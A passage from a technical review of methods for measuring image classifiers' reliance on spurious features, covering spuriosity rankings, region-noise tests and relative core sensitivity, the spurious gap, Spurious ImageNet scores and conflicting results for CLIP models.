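Here S(c) is the set of neurons that workers labelled spurious for the class, and φ_j(x) is the activation of neuron j. μ_jc and σ_jc are the mean and standard deviation of that activation over the images of the class. Each term measures how many standard deviations the image's activation lies above or below the class average, and the score is the mean of these terms. Computing the score takes one pass of the images through the robust model.

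Suppose that "otter" has two spurious neurons. One responds to water, with a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the other to rocks, with a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.2. An invented photograph of a swimming otter activates them at 2.5 and 0.3:

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{2.5-1.5}{0.5}+\frac{0.3-0.4}{0.2}\right)=\frac{2.0-0.5}{2}=0.75$$

An invented photograph of an otter asleep on dry rocks activates them at 0.6 and 0.7:

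$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{0.6-1.5}{0.5}+\frac{0.7-0.4}{0.2}\right)=\frac{-1.8+1.5}{2}=-0.15$$

The swimming otter correctly ranks higher. But the otter on the rocks scores close to the class average even though the picture has no water, because the rocks raise its score. Someone looking for otters without water would do better to sort by the water neuron alone. This problem arises only in classes with at least two spurious features. The 357 classes with at least one spurious feature have 1.8 on average.

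Without the division by σ, neurons with a larger spread would dominate the score. Standardising gives every spurious neuron the same influence, including those that add little to the class score. It also makes scores relative to each class, so an otter image and a lighter image that both score −1 may contain different amounts of their spurious cues. If nearly every photograph of a class shows the cue, even the lowest-ranked images may show some of it.

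*Hard ImageNet* used an earlier version of the score. Moayeri and colleagues ranked the images of a class separately on each of its five spurious neurons and averaged the ranks. Ranks are less sensitive to a few extreme activations, but they don't show how much the activations of two images differ.

### What sorting reveals

Images at the low end of a ranking lack the usual surroundings of their class. For "otter", Wang and colleagues found that the low end shows otters on land. The high end shows beetles pictured with human hands for "rhinoceros beetle", and flames in the dark for "lighter". The lighters at the low end are much easier to see than those at the high end, so an image without the usual cue is not necessarily difficult. In an audit, the ranking is mainly useful for comparing a classifier's accuracy at the two ends without collecting or altering photographs.

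Sorting can also suggest cues missing from the labels. In *Hard ImageNet*, the highest-ranked howler monkeys are all photographed from below, against trees and sky. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that the viewpoint may itself be a spurious feature. A heatmap could not show this, because a camera angle has no location in the image.

Wang and colleagues also found the skin-colour pattern in CelebA's hair classes by comparing a few images from each end of the ranking. Counting skin colours in, say, the top and bottom 20% of each hair class would show how strong the pattern is.

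Images can be sorted by core features in the same way. On Waterbirds, one core neuron responds to long curved necks, so waterbirds without such necks rank lowest. A classifier might also handle this minority badly, but spuriosity would not identify them, because the neck is part of the bird.

There is weaker evidence that the lowest-ranked images lack the cue than that highly ranked images contain it. The crowd studies support only the claim about highly ranked images, because they covered only the top 20% of each class. Wang and colleagues checked the lowest-ranked images only by eye, comparing the ten highest and ten lowest images of five randomly chosen classes. Cues such as lake water and branches were clearly more common in the highest-ranked images. The contrast was weaker in the validation images, since there are about 25 times fewer of them to choose from.

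### Sorting images without neurons

Later methods have replaced the neurons with models that detect things described in words. *SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) uses the language model GPT-4 to list 32 objects or background elements that often appear with a class. The detector OWLv2 then searches each image for them. An image's score for each item is the detector's highest confidence that the item is present.

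Hosseini and colleagues also asked people whether the cue was present in top-ranked images and absent from bottom-ranked ones, a check that the spuriosity rankings lack. People agreed with the detector 93% of the time on COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes, and 90% of the time on ImageNet. They developed a new method partly because the neuron-based audit had found no spurious feature for nearly two thirds of ImageNet classes.

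Hosseini and colleagues remove cues that the detector would have difficulty detecting, such as sunlight, and their method can test only cues that GPT-4 proposes. *SPELUNKA* (2026) does not need a list of proposed cues. It uses one model to caption every image and another to extract the objects, descriptions and settings from each caption. It then merges synonyms and records which items are present in each image.

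Captions can reveal cues that nobody thought to list, but they may omit an ordinary background, and recording only whether a caption mentions a cue doesn't rank images by how prominent the cue is. Neuron activations provide that ranking, and neurons also respond to patterns that are hard to describe. But they don't come with names, so people still have to look at images to identify what each neuron detects.

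## Testing reliance by adding noise to image regions

The neurons and their labels come from the reference model, so they only suggest what another classifier might rely on. Crowd workers judged a neuron for water to be spurious for "drake", for example, but the model under audit might ignore water. The first way to test this was to add noise to the region that contains the pattern and count how many more mistakes the model under audit makes.

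Singla and Feizi damage the region with random noise:

$$x' = x + \sigma\,(z \odot m)$$

Here x is the photograph, with pixel values between 0 and 1, and m is the soft mask from the neuron's activation map. The noise z consists of independent random numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and σ sets its strength. At the usual setting of σ = 0.25, a pixel where the mask is 1 typically shifts by about 64 of the 255 brightness levels, and a pixel where the mask is 0.1 shifts by about 6. Pixels outside the mask stay the same.

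Filling the region with black would remove the pattern more thoroughly, but ImageNet classifiers were not trained on photographs with black patches, so an error could come from the unfamiliar patch rather than the missing water. Noise also leaves the content visible, which limits the damage when a mask covers the wrong place. But noisy water still looks like water, so a classifier could depend on water and pass the test.

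### One feature at a time

For each class-feature pair, Singla and Feizi added noise to the feature in the 65 images that most activate its neuron and measured the drop in a standard ResNet-50's accuracy. Each image accounts for 1.54 percentage points. Without noise, the model classified 95.4% of drakes correctly. Noise on either of the two spurious features, one of which was water, lowered accuracy by at least 41.5 points, while noise on any of the three core features, such as the bird's head, lowered it by at most 4.6. For "band aid", noise on the fingers lowered accuracy by 41.54 points, or 27 of the 65 images.

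A classifier can rely heavily on a feature for some classes and very little for others. Adding noise to the region of neuron 925, which probably detects water, reduced accuracy by 41.5 points for drakes and 27.7 for hippopotamuses, but by 4.6 for black swans and 3.1 for both American coots and red-breasted mergansers. We can therefore infer little from a "spurious" label about how much a given classifier depends on the feature.

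In 34 of the 93 classes with a spurious feature, noise on some spurious feature lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on some core feature. This criterion is lenient because a class can meet it when one core feature hardly matters, even if another core feature matters more than any spurious one.

The comparison also depends on mask size. A background usually covers more of the picture than a beak, so the same σ adds more noise in total. For 15 of the classes, Singla and Feizi therefore raised σ for the core feature where it had received less noise, until the total amounts (the average ℓ2 length of the change) were similar. The table shows the fall in accuracy, in points, for six of these classes.

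| Class | Spurious feature, σ = 0.25 | Core feature, σ = 0.25 | Core feature, similar total noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wok | 46.2 | 1.5 | 3.1 |
| Lycaenid (a butterfly) | 43.1 | 3.1 | 16.9 |
| Titi (a monkey) | 38.5 | 1.5 | Accuracy rose by 12.3 |
| Ostrich | 20.0 | 0.0 | 6.2 |
| Bulbul (a bird) | 27.7 | 4.6 | 29.2 |
| House finch | 24.6 | 3.1 | 60.0 |

The trends after this adjustment are less similar than Singla and Feizi say. The gap stayed at 20 points or more in seven of the 15 classes, including "drake" and "band aid". It shrank in four others, and in the last four the core feature mattered more, though only by one image for the bulbul. The adjusted comparison isn't neutral either, because it puts stronger noise on a smaller area. "Band aid" is the most convincing case, because its core feature and one of its finger features received nearly the same amount of noise even before the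 adjustment.

### Core accuracy and spurious accuracy

To summarise a whole model, Singla and Feizi merge the masks of all the spurious features in an image by taking the highest value at each pixel:

$$s_{p,q} = \max_{j \in S(i)} m^{(j)}_{p,q}$$

S(i) is the set of spurious features of class i. Core accuracy is the share of images that the model still gets right after noise on s, averaged over the classes:

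$$\text{acc}^{(C)} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{i \in T}\frac{1}{|D_i|}\sum_{x \in D_i}\mathbf{1}\big[h(x+\sigma(z\odot s)) = i\big]$$

T is the set of classes, D_i is the set of images of class i that have a spurious mask, and h(·) is the model's prediction. Core accuracy is named for the regions left intact, because the model must rely on the core regions when noise is added to the spurious ones. Spurious accuracy is calculated the same way, but with noise added to the core regions. A model that relies on the object should have high core accuracy and low spurious accuracy.

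Singla and Feizi measured the accuracy of four standard models (ResNet-50, Wide ResNet-50-2, EfficientNet-B4 and EfficientNet-B7) with noise added to either the core or the spurious regions. At every noise level, accuracy fell by about the same amount in both cases. They concluded that the models do not differentiate between the two. Neuhaus and colleagues argued that this result leaves it unclear whether the spurious features are harmful.

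Neuhaus and colleagues are right that adding noise to image regions can't show whether a feature is harmful. A harmful feature has to trigger the class without the object, and in this test the object is always in the picture. For example, noise can show that a classifier needs the feeder to recognise some hummingbirds, but it can't show that a feeder alone is enough to make the classifier predict "hummingbird".

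The conclusion that models treat the two regions alike is also weaker than it looks. Accuracy could fall equally under both kinds of noise because the core and spurious masks overlap, so both damage mostly the same pixels. The two accuracies also come from different images, since an image counts towards core accuracy only if it has a spurious mask. And an average can hide large differences between classes. The model classified both "triumphal arch" and "ostrich" perfectly without noise, but at the extreme setting of σ = 2, core accuracy was about 40% for "triumphal arch" and almost zero for "ostrich".

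### A revised measure and 42 models

*Core Risk Minimization* changed the test to address some of these problems. Singla and colleagues note that 985 classes have a core feature but only 357 have a spurious one, so the original accuracies were measured on different sets of classes. Spurious masks are also less reliable than core masks. They therefore use only images with at least one core mask and treat everything outside the core as spurious.

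They first enlarge the core mask, because activation maps often miss part of the object. Each of 15 rounds replaces every pixel's value with the highest value in the 5 by 5 square around it, which extends the mask by 30 pixels in every direction. In an image 224 pixels wide, this margin can include much of the water around a duck. The new "spurious" region includes backgrounds that nobody has identified as cues.

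A model that tolerates noise well will lose little accuracy in either test, so the gap between its two accuracies will be small whatever it relies on. To correct for this, Singla and colleagues divide the gap by the largest gap possible for a model with the same mean accuracy ā. They call the result relative core sensitivity (RCS):

$$\text{RCS} = \frac{\text{acc}^{(C)}-\text{acc}^{(S)}}{2\min(\bar a,\,1-\bar a)}$$

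A standard ResNet-50 has a core accuracy of 84.47% and a spurious accuracy of 57.59%, so the gap is 26.88 points and the mean is 71.03%. The largest possible gap with that mean is 57.94 points, between accuracies of 100% and 42.06%. The RCS is therefore 26.88 / 57.94, or 0.46.

All 42 models lost more accuracy from noise on the core than from noise outside it, so the revised test did not reproduce the earlier finding of equal drops. Convolutional networks such as ResNets, which build up patterns from neighbouring pixels, had an average RCS of 0.41. Vision transformers, which divide the image into patches and combine information from all of them, averaged 0.23. Zero-shot CLIP models with transformers, which classified images by comparing them with text descriptions and had no training on ImageNet labels, scored lowest, with an average of 0.13. Adversarial training lowered the average for ResNets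 from 0.44 to 0.38.

Singla and colleagues suggest that transformers lack the built-in preference for local patterns that convolutional networks have, and that heavy alteration of training images may also play a part. They present both ideas as conjectures. Before explaining the differences, though, it is worth checking how much of them comes from the formula. When the mean accuracy is at least 50%, RCS can also be written in terms of error rates:

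$$\text{RCS} = \frac{e_{\text{core}}-e_{\text{outside}}}{e_{\text{core}}+e_{\text{outside}}}$$

where e_core is the error rate with noise on the core and e_outside the error rate with noise outside it. Mistakes that a model makes even without noise appear in both rates. They cancel in the numerator but add up in the denominator, so they lower the score without telling us anything about reliance. The last column of the table avoids this by dividing the fall in accuracy from noise on the core by the fall from noise outside it.

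| Model | Accuracy without noise | Core accuracy | Spurious accuracy | RCS | Ratio of falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.22% | 84.47% | 57.59% | 0.46 | 4.5 |
| Robust ResNet-50, ε = 1 | 91.66% | 84.56% | 56.12% | 0.48 | 5.0 |
| Robust ResNet-50, ε = 3 | 81.98% | 76.90% | 56.26% | 0.31 | 5.1 |
| DeiT-B (transformer) | 95.76% | 94.62% | 91.61% | 0.22 | 3.6 |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 68.71% | 55.85% | 31.18% | 0.28 | 2.9 |
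| CLIP ViT-B/32 (transformer) | 73.08% | 65.41% | 55.83% | 0.12 | 2.2 |

By this ratio, the robust ResNet-50 with ε = 3 depends on the core slightly more than the standard one, although its RCS is much lower. For the smaller ResNet-18, the ratio falls from 5.5 in the standard model to 4.1 in the robust one. These data are therefore weak evidence against adversarial training, especially as RCS did not fall at all for ε = 1. DeiT-B is still below ResNet-50, but the gap is smaller than in RCS. The CLIP transformers are near the bottom on both measures.

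The two measures differ most on ViT-T/16, a small transformer. It has the fourth-highest RCS of all 42 models but the lowest ratio of falls, because noise anywhere severely reduces its accuracy. The ratio is meaningless for four models, which were more accurate with noise outside the core than with no noise, by up to several points. Still, the ranking changes too much between the two measures to support fine distinctions between models.

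### Outlines drawn by hand

The activation maps add another uncertainty, since they come from a single robust model and mark patterns only roughly. RIVAL10 avoids this by using outlines drawn by people. It has about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten classes, such as "ship" and "deer", with outlines of the object and of 18 attributes, such as wings and wheels. The outlines are imperfect. On check questions, the overlap between a worker's outline and the correct one averaged 74.5% of the total area the two covered (intersection over union).

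In *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022) introduced the formula that later became RCS. They called it relative foreground sensitivity and used it to compare the effects of noise inside and outside the object's outline. They froze each network, trained a new head for the ten classes, and tested it at seven noise levels from σ = 30/255 to 210/255, with ten random draws for each image and level. Every model exceeded 90% accuracy without noise, so mistakes that models make even without noise distort this comparison less than the one among the 42 models.

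Robust ResNets had the lowest foreground sensitivity of any group, far below standard ResNets. This is better evidence that adversarial training increases reliance on backgrounds. It still conflicts with the evaluation of 42 models, where only ε = 3 lowered the score, because the choice of ε made little difference on RIVAL10. The new heads may explain part of the disagreement since, as Singla and colleagues point out, a head for ten broad classes may ignore details needed to tell 1,000 classes apart.

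At low noise levels, transformers sometimes had lower foreground sensitivity than ResNets, but their sensitivity rose as the noise got stronger, while that of ResNets stayed about the same. The evaluation of 42 models used only σ = 0.25, or about 64/255, which is near the bottom of the range tested on RIVAL10. Stronger noise might well have reduced or reversed the gap between transformers and convolutional networks.

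Moayeri and colleagues also replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. Accuracy fell most for robust ResNets and for SimCLR, a network that learned without labels by matching altered copies of the same photograph. The result for robust ResNets agrees with the noise test, but transformers did well despite their low RCS.

The effect of noise also depended on the class. Across models, noise in the background often impaired the recognition of ships more than noise on the ship itself. Moayeri and colleagues then looked for photographs in which GradCAM heatmaps lay mostly off the object, and found that the heatmaps highlighted water and coasts for ships, and branches and bird feeders for birds. But heatmaps alone would not have revealed how much the models differed in foreground sensitivity, because their average overlap with the objects was about the same for every model.

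The RIVAL10 outlines can also be used to check the robust model's masks. For each attribute, Moayeri and colleagues picked the neuron whose heatmaps best matched the outlines on ten training images per class. On new photographs, the average intersection over union was above 0.5 in the cases they examined. If the heatmap and outline are equal in area, a value of 0.5 means that a third of the heatmap lies outside the outline. These were the best neurons for their attributes, so an ordinary mask probably puts even more of its noise in the wrong place.

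*Hard ImageNet Dataset* (Moayeri, Singla and Feizi, 2022) applies similar tests to the 15 classes in which workers judged all five neurons to be spurious. The tests add noise, remove regions, or compare heatmaps with the objects' outlines. Models relied on spurious features far more in these classes than in RIVAL10. This supports the workers' labels, because the outlines used to measure that reliance don't depend on the neurons.

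Part of the difference may come from the smaller objects in Hard ImageNet, because noise on them changes fewer pixels. Moayeri and colleagues repeated the test on RIVAL10 with equal total noise and got similar results, but the size imbalance between object and background is greater in Hard ImageNet. Small objects could also cause real reliance on context. *Corner Cases* (Fatima, Jung and Keuper, 2025) reports that the size and position of objects in a dataset can affect how much a model relies on spurious features.

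### Removing colour, texture or shape

Adding noise to a region shows that the region matters to the model, but not which information in it the model uses. Wang and colleagues tried three corruptions that each remove mainly one kind of information. Turning a region grey removes its colour, and blurring it removes its texture. Cutting it into patches and rotating each by a random multiple of 90 degrees breaks up long edges, which disrupts its shape. They applied all three to the 65 most activating images for each of the 5,000 class-feature pairs. For spurious features, they left out any part of the mask that overlapped the core region.

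Some of the results match what a person would expect. A classifier needed the colour of the body to recognise a European green lizard. In a photograph of a bookcase, rotating patches of the books, which are a spurious feature, changed the prediction to "tobacco shop". In another photograph, blurring a keyboard on a desk corrected a wrong prediction, so the keyboard had caused the error.

Wang and colleagues compared a ResNet-50 with DeiT-Small, a transformer of similar size. The two models' falls in accuracy across pairs and corruptions correlated at 0.724, which they take as evidence that what models rely on depends more on the data than on the model's design. They call this number r in one place in their appendix and r² in another. If it is r, the falls in one model account for about half of the variance in the other's. The correlation may overstate the similarity, because corrupting a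 large region should hurt any model more than corrupting a small one. Comparing pairs with masks of similar size would remove this effect.

The two models differed most on rotated patches, which often hurt the ResNet's performance but hardly affected the transformer's. Wang and colleagues attribute this to transformers' general tolerance of rearranged patches. The transformer may therefore still rely on a feature even if rotating patches causes only a small drop in performance.

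### Objections to noise

One of three reasons Wang and colleagues gave up noise as their main measure of reliance is that noisy photographs are unnatural. An auditor wants to know how a classifier responds to a drake on grass, and its response to a drake on noisy water may be a poor predictor of that. Noise is also a new pattern, so a network may react to it even if it never used the water underneath. This would violate Singla and colleagues' assumption that noise has no effect in a region that the model ignores.

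Another problem is that results change with the strength of the noise, and the method doesn't determine which strength is right. For the house finch, noise on the core feature lowered accuracy by 3.1 points at σ = 0.25 and by 60.0 at σ = 0.4. The classifier seems to depend mostly on the background at the weaker setting, but equally on the core and spurious features at the stronger one.

Wang and colleagues also object that some models, especially transformers, were trained on noisy images. Such a model may stay accurate because it has learned to handle noise, not because it ignores the region. RCS was meant to correct for this, but the ViT-T/16 result suggests that it only partly does. The results for zero-shot CLIP models are uncertain for a similar reason. These models did badly here but were the least biased when Wang and colleagues tested models on unaltered photographs.

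Neuhaus and colleagues add that other ways of hiding a region also have faults. Masking only the object leaves its silhouette, from which a classifier may still recognise it, and covering the object with a box can hide much of the rest of the picture.

Noise tests would be easier to interpret if researchers also added the same noise, with a mask of the same shape and size, to a part of the photograph that contains neither the object nor the suspected cue. If accuracy fell by 40 points with noise on the water, the suspected cue, and by 5 with noise on an empty patch of sky, reliance on the water would be a much more likely explanation for the larger drop than the noise itself.

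## Testing reliance with natural images

Noise tests are limited because a classifier may react to the noise itself and because the object is always in the picture. Two later tests avoid the first problem by using unaltered photographs. The spurious gap compares photographs of an object with and without its usual surroundings. Spurious ImageNet, a set of test images, also avoids the second problem by showing the surroundings without the object.

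### The spurious gap

Wang and colleagues sort the 50 validation images of a class by spuriosity, which measures how strongly an image activates the neurons that workers labelled spurious for that class. They then compare the accuracy of the model under audit on the ten highest-ranked images, H_c, and the ten lowest-ranked, L_c:

$$\text{gap}_c = \text{acc}(H_c) - \text{acc}(L_c)$$

Suppose that a classifier recognises 9 of the 10 otters with the most water around them and 6 of the 10 with the least. The gap is 30 points, but with so few images its standard error is

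$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{10} + \frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{10}} \approx 0.18$$

or 18 points. A gap of 30 points is less than two standard errors from zero, so it is weak evidence that this classifier relies on water. Averaging over all 357 classes with a spurious feature reduces the error to about one point, which makes a model's average gap much more reliable than its gap for any single class.

Wang and colleagues measured the gaps of 89 models, including convolutional networks, transformers, CLIP models and robust ResNets. All of them were less accurate on the low-spuriosity images, by 10 to 30 points on average. Differences this large can't be due to sampling error.

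Spurious gaps could be partly due to something other than the spurious cue, though. A noise test compares two versions of the same photograph, while the spurious gap is measured between different photographs, which may also differ in camera angle or in how large the object appears. This problem has already come up with CounterAnimal, a similar test for CLIP models. *SwordBench* (2026) describes it as photographs of 45 kinds of animal, some in their typical habitat and some against an unusual background, such as polar bears on grass. The CounterAnimal paper attributes the lower accuracy on the unusual photographs mainly to the background, but *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) argues that it comes from changes in viewpoint and scale and from confusion between similar classes.

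The same could be true of some spurious gaps. The bias can also go the other way, since the lighters with the lowest spuriosity are easier to see than those with the highest. Comparing only images with objects of similar size would remove one of these differences, but with 50 validation images per class, few matches would be available.

The choice of ten images also matters. Wang and colleagues report that their results are stable when this number changes, but Hosseini and colleagues, who applied the same measure to vision-language models, found that gaps shrank as they included more images and levelled off at about 60 on each side. Gaps from ten images may therefore reflect the extremes of a class more than its typical photographs.

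### Whether models share the same biases

Wang and colleagues found that the variance in gaps was 3.1 times as large between classes as between models. They take this as further evidence that reliance depends more on the data than on the model. Classes certainly differ in how closely a cue accompanies the object, but sampling error explains some of the extra variance. Each model's average gap covers 357 classes and thousands of images, while each class's average covers 89 models but only 20 images, so a few very difficult images can distort a class's average however many models are included.

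They also compared the class gaps of every pair of models and found an average correlation of 0.69. (They call this number r² in one place in the appendix, but the figure cited there gives Pearson's r.) One model's gaps therefore account for about half of the variance in another's.

Some of this correlation must come from testing every model on the same photographs. If one of the ten low-spuriosity otter images is blurred or shows a tiny otter, most models will misclassify it and their gaps for "otter" will rise, whether or not they use water. The gaps would correlate even if the ranking were meaningless. If two models' errors on individual images within a class had a correlation of 0.5 and we ranked the images at random, the models' gaps would also have a correlation of about 0.5.

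The figure of 0.69 therefore needs a baseline, which Wang and colleagues don't report. It would be easy to get one by shuffling the images within each class and computing the correlations again. If the baseline were 0.3, most of the agreement would probably reflect shared reliance on the cues, but if it were 0.6, the result would provide little evidence about spurious features.

Zero-shot CLIP models had the lowest correlations with the others. This fits the view that training data matters most, because CLIP was trained on captioned images and the other models on ImageNet. But zero-shot CLIP also classifies images differently, by matching them to text, and this could explain the low correlations too.

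### Negative gaps and label errors

In 56 of the 357 classes (15.7%), the models were less accurate on average when the spurious features were strongly present. The most striking example is "car wheel", where accuracy was 54.2 points lower on the high-spuriosity images. The spurious feature is the metallic body of a car. A photograph that shows a lot of bodywork usually shows a whole car, so the model predicts one of ImageNet's several car classes instead.

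Wang and colleagues call this spurious feature collision. It can happen when a feature is more strongly associated with another class, often because it is part of that class's object. The model still relies on the bodywork, but as evidence against "car wheel". Negative gaps cancel positive ones, so a model's average gap understates its reliance on spurious features.

However, the 15.7% figure is weak evidence that collisions are common. If every class had a true gap of 15 points and a standard error of 15 points, about 16% of the measured gaps would be negative by chance. A gap of −54 points would almost never occur this way, so the extreme cases need another explanation.

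Wang and colleagues found that many of the images behind the most negative gaps showed several objects. The most prominent object, such as a car, a computer monitor or a spider, often belonged to a class other than the labelled one. They checked this with the ReaL labels, a later relabelling of the ImageNet validation set that records when an image contains objects from more than one class.

| Validation images | Share with objects from several classes |
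|---|---|
| All images | 14% |
| Top 10% by spuriosity, five classes with the most negative gaps | 80% |
| Bottom 10% by spuriosity, same five classes | 8% |
| High spuriosity, all classes with gaps below −20 points | 42% |

The top 10% of a class is only five images, so the 80% is 20 of 25 images and the 8% is 2 of 25. The difference is still far too large to be due to chance.

These results show that a negative gap can come from the labels. When a model predicts "sports car" for a photograph of a sports car, the prediction is reasonable and counts as wrong only because ImageNet allows one label per image. An auditor who finds a large negative gap should therefore check the labels of the high-spuriosity images before attributing the gap to the model.

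Wang and colleagues also suggest a way to repair such images automatically. They average the activation maps of the class's core neurons, keep only the pixels above 0.9, and draw a box around them. They enlarge the box by 20%, extend it to a square, and crop the image to it. For "car wheel", this should leave the wheel and remove most of the car. They show examples but don't measure how often the crop is right. The crop depends on the activation maps, which may be less reliable for images that activate the core neurons weakly.

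### Photographs that show the feature without the object

A spurious gap shows that a model recognises an object better in its usual surroundings, but not that the surroundings alone are enough to trigger the class, which is what makes a feature harmful. Neuhaus and colleagues built Spurious ImageNet to test this directly. It covers 100 of their 322 spurious features, each from a different class, with 75 photographs per feature. Every photograph shows the feature but no object of the class, for example graffiti without a freight car, eucalyptus leaves without a koala, or a US flag without a flagpole.

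They found the photographs in OpenImages, a collection of about 9 million pictures:

1. Four ImageNet classifiers labelled the images. One was the robust ResNet-50 that had supplied the features, and the other three were standard networks (ResNeXt-101, EfficientNet-B5 and ConvNeXt-B).
2. For each feature, the researchers kept the images that at least two of the four classifiers assigned to the class.
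3. They sorted these images by α, the contribution of the feature's neural PCA component to the robust model's class score.
4. Two people went through the images from the top, and kept those that both judged to show the feature without the object.

Neuhaus and colleagues had already used a stricter rule to collect illustrations for a few classes. From the 625 top-ranked images that the robust model assigned to a class, they kept those that did not show the class object but that all three standard networks also assigned to the class. This left between 77 images (for "hummingbird") and 179 (for "freight car") per class. Some images contained an object from another ImageNet class. For example, all four networks labelled an image of a grasshopper among leaves "koala".

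### How the score works

For each class, the score compares the 75 photographs in Spurious ImageNet with the 50 ImageNet validation images of the class. It measures how often the model gives the real object a higher probability than the feature alone:

$$\text{AUC}_k = \frac{1}{50 \times 75}\sum_{x \in V_k}\sum_{s \in U_k} \mathbf{1}\big[p_k(x) > p_k(s)\big]$$

Here V_k is the set of validation images, U_k is the set of photographs with only the feature, and p_k is the probability that the model assigns to class k. Ties count as half. AUC (area under the curve) is a standard measure of how well a score separates two groups. A value of 1 means every hummingbird image gets a higher probability of "hummingbird" than every feeder image, and 0.5 means the model doesn't separate them.

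In an invented example, two hummingbird images have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, and two feeder images have 0.7 and 0.2. The hummingbird image has the higher probability in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75.

A good classifier should score close to 1, because none of the photographs shows the object. But a high AUC doesn't mean that the model classifies the photographs correctly. For "quill", whose spurious feature is handwriting, a version of the ConvNeXt-L network had an AUC of 0.93 but still labelled more than 70% of the photographs "quill". Its AUC was high because it was slightly less confident about handwriting than about real quills. For "puck", the AUC was 0.69 and the model labelled all 75 photographs "puck". Neuhaus and colleagues conclude that the classifier never learned what a puck looks like, because the puck is so often invisible in ImageNet.

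The score can also be low for a reason unrelated to spurious features. If a model often fails to recognise real hummingbirds, it gives them low probabilities, and feeders can then score higher than them without being classified as hummingbirds. This matters most for robust models because they are less accurate. Reporting the AUC together with the share of the photographs that a model assigns to the class would solve both problems.

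### Scores on Spurious ImageNet

The table shows the mean AUC over the 100 classes for some of the models. ImageNet-1k is the usual dataset with 1,000 classes, and ImageNet-21k is a larger one with about 21,000.

| Model | Training data | ImageNet accuracy | Mean AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | ImageNet-1k | 57.4% | 0.630 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-1k | 81.2% | 0.851 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-1k | 84.8% | 0.803 |
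| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k, then 1k | 87.0% | 0.910 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k only | – | 0.943 |
| ViT-B (transformer) | ImageNet-1k | 81.1% | 0.850 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21k, then 1k | 86.0% | 0.917 |
| VOLO-D5 (transformer) | ImageNet-1k | 87.1% | 0.882 |
| EVA-G CLIP (transformer) | Larger image collections, then 1k | 89.8% | 0.919 |

VOLO-D5 scored highest among the models trained only on ImageNet-1k. Pretraining on ImageNet-21k helped considerably, probably because ImageNet-21k has separate classes for some of the spurious features, including flags, bird feeders and eucalyptus. A network trained to tell a feeder from a hummingbird can no longer treat the feeder as evidence for the bird. Several classes still remained difficult after fine-tuning on ImageNet-1k, and the AUC for classes such as "bakery", "flagpole" and "wing" could be as low as 0.5.

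Models usually lost part of the gain when fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k. ConvNeXt-L, for example, fell from 0.943 to 0.910. Neuhaus and colleagues report that Swin-B, a transformer, rose from 0.808 to 0.877, which contradicts their statement that Swin also lost part of the gain.

### How the selection affects the scores

Every photograph in Spurious ImageNet had to fool at least two of the four classifiers, which makes the test harder for those four than for other models, and probably also for networks of similar design. The scores of the standard models trained only on ImageNet-1k are consistent with this. Networks from the three standard families used in the selection (ResNeXt, EfficientNet and ConvNeXt) scored between 0.779 and 0.834, while newer families not used in it (EfficientNetV2, ConvNeXtV2, DeiT3, ViT and VOLO) scored between 0.845 and 0.882. Accuracy doesn't explain the difference,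 because a small DeiT3 with 81.4% accuracy scored higher than ConvNeXt-L with 84.8%.

The comparison between the two ConvNeXt-L models may therefore exaggerate the benefit of pretraining. ConvNeXt-B was used to help choose the photographs, and the ConvNeXt-L trained only on ImageNet-1k is more similar to it than the pretrained version is. ViT-B is a fairer test because no transformer was used in the selection. Its score rose by 0.067 with pretraining, compared with 0.107 for ConvNeXt-L, so a substantial benefit remains.

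The dataset also can't show how often a feature triggers a class in everyday photographs, because the selection excluded feeders that most classifiers handled correctly. When they evaluated their repair method, Neuhaus and colleagues collected ten photographs each of bird feeders, buildings by canals and US flags, without using any model to choose them. The unrepaired robust ResNet-50 labelled six of the feeders "hummingbird", eight of the canal scenes "gondola" and seven of the flags "flagpole".

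The robust model misclassified 21 of the 30 photographs, so these three features often trigger their classes in that model, not just in hand-picked cases. Running the same test on standard models, with more features and photographs, would be a valuable addition to the benchmark.

### Why the verdicts on CLIP differ

The noise test, the spurious gap and Spurious ImageNet seem to give conflicting results for CLIP. Singla and colleagues concluded from their noise test that zero-shot CLIP transformers are "highly susceptible" to spurious features. Wang and colleagues found zero-shot CLIP models unusually robust, and Neuhaus and colleagues found that models pretrained with CLIP still depend on harmful features.

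Wang and colleagues based their verdict on effective robustness, not on the size of the gap. They fitted a line that predicts a model's accuracy on low-spuriosity images from its accuracy on high-spuriosity images, and measured how far each model lies above or below it. Suppose that the line predicts 70% for a model that scores 85% on the high-spuriosity images. A model that scores 74% instead has an effective robustness of 4 points, although it still has a gap of 11 points. Zero-shot CLIP models had the highest effective robustness and adversarially trained models the lowest. (One sentence in the introduction to their paper reverses the two, but the results section and the appendix agree.)

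The result for adversarially trained models needs some caution because the ranking uses neurons from one of them. Those neurons add directly to that model's class scores, so its scores tend to be lower on low-spuriosity images almost by construction. This doesn't affect the comparison between CLIP and standard models.

*From What to How* (2025) tested how well several zero-shot CLIP transformers separate images of a class from misleading images without the object, including examples of 50 of the spurious features that Neuhaus and colleagues had found. CLIP was more robust to these than linear classifiers were, and larger versions did better. CLIP did much worse when a class name was ambiguous, such as "crane" for a bird or a machine, or when the image contained misleading text.

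| Test | Type of CLIP model | Object in the image? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise (Singla and colleagues) | Zero-shot | Yes | Transformers had the lowest relative core sensitivity of 42 models |
| Spurious gap (Wang and colleagues) | Zero-shot | Yes | Highest effective robustness of 89 models |
| Spurious gap (Wang and colleagues) | New head trained on ImageNet | Yes | Much lower effective robustness than zero-shot |
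| Misleading images (*From What to How*) | Zero-shot | No | More robust than linear classifiers |
| Spurious ImageNet (Neuhaus and colleagues) | ImageNet classification head | No | Mean AUC of 0.858 to 0.919 |

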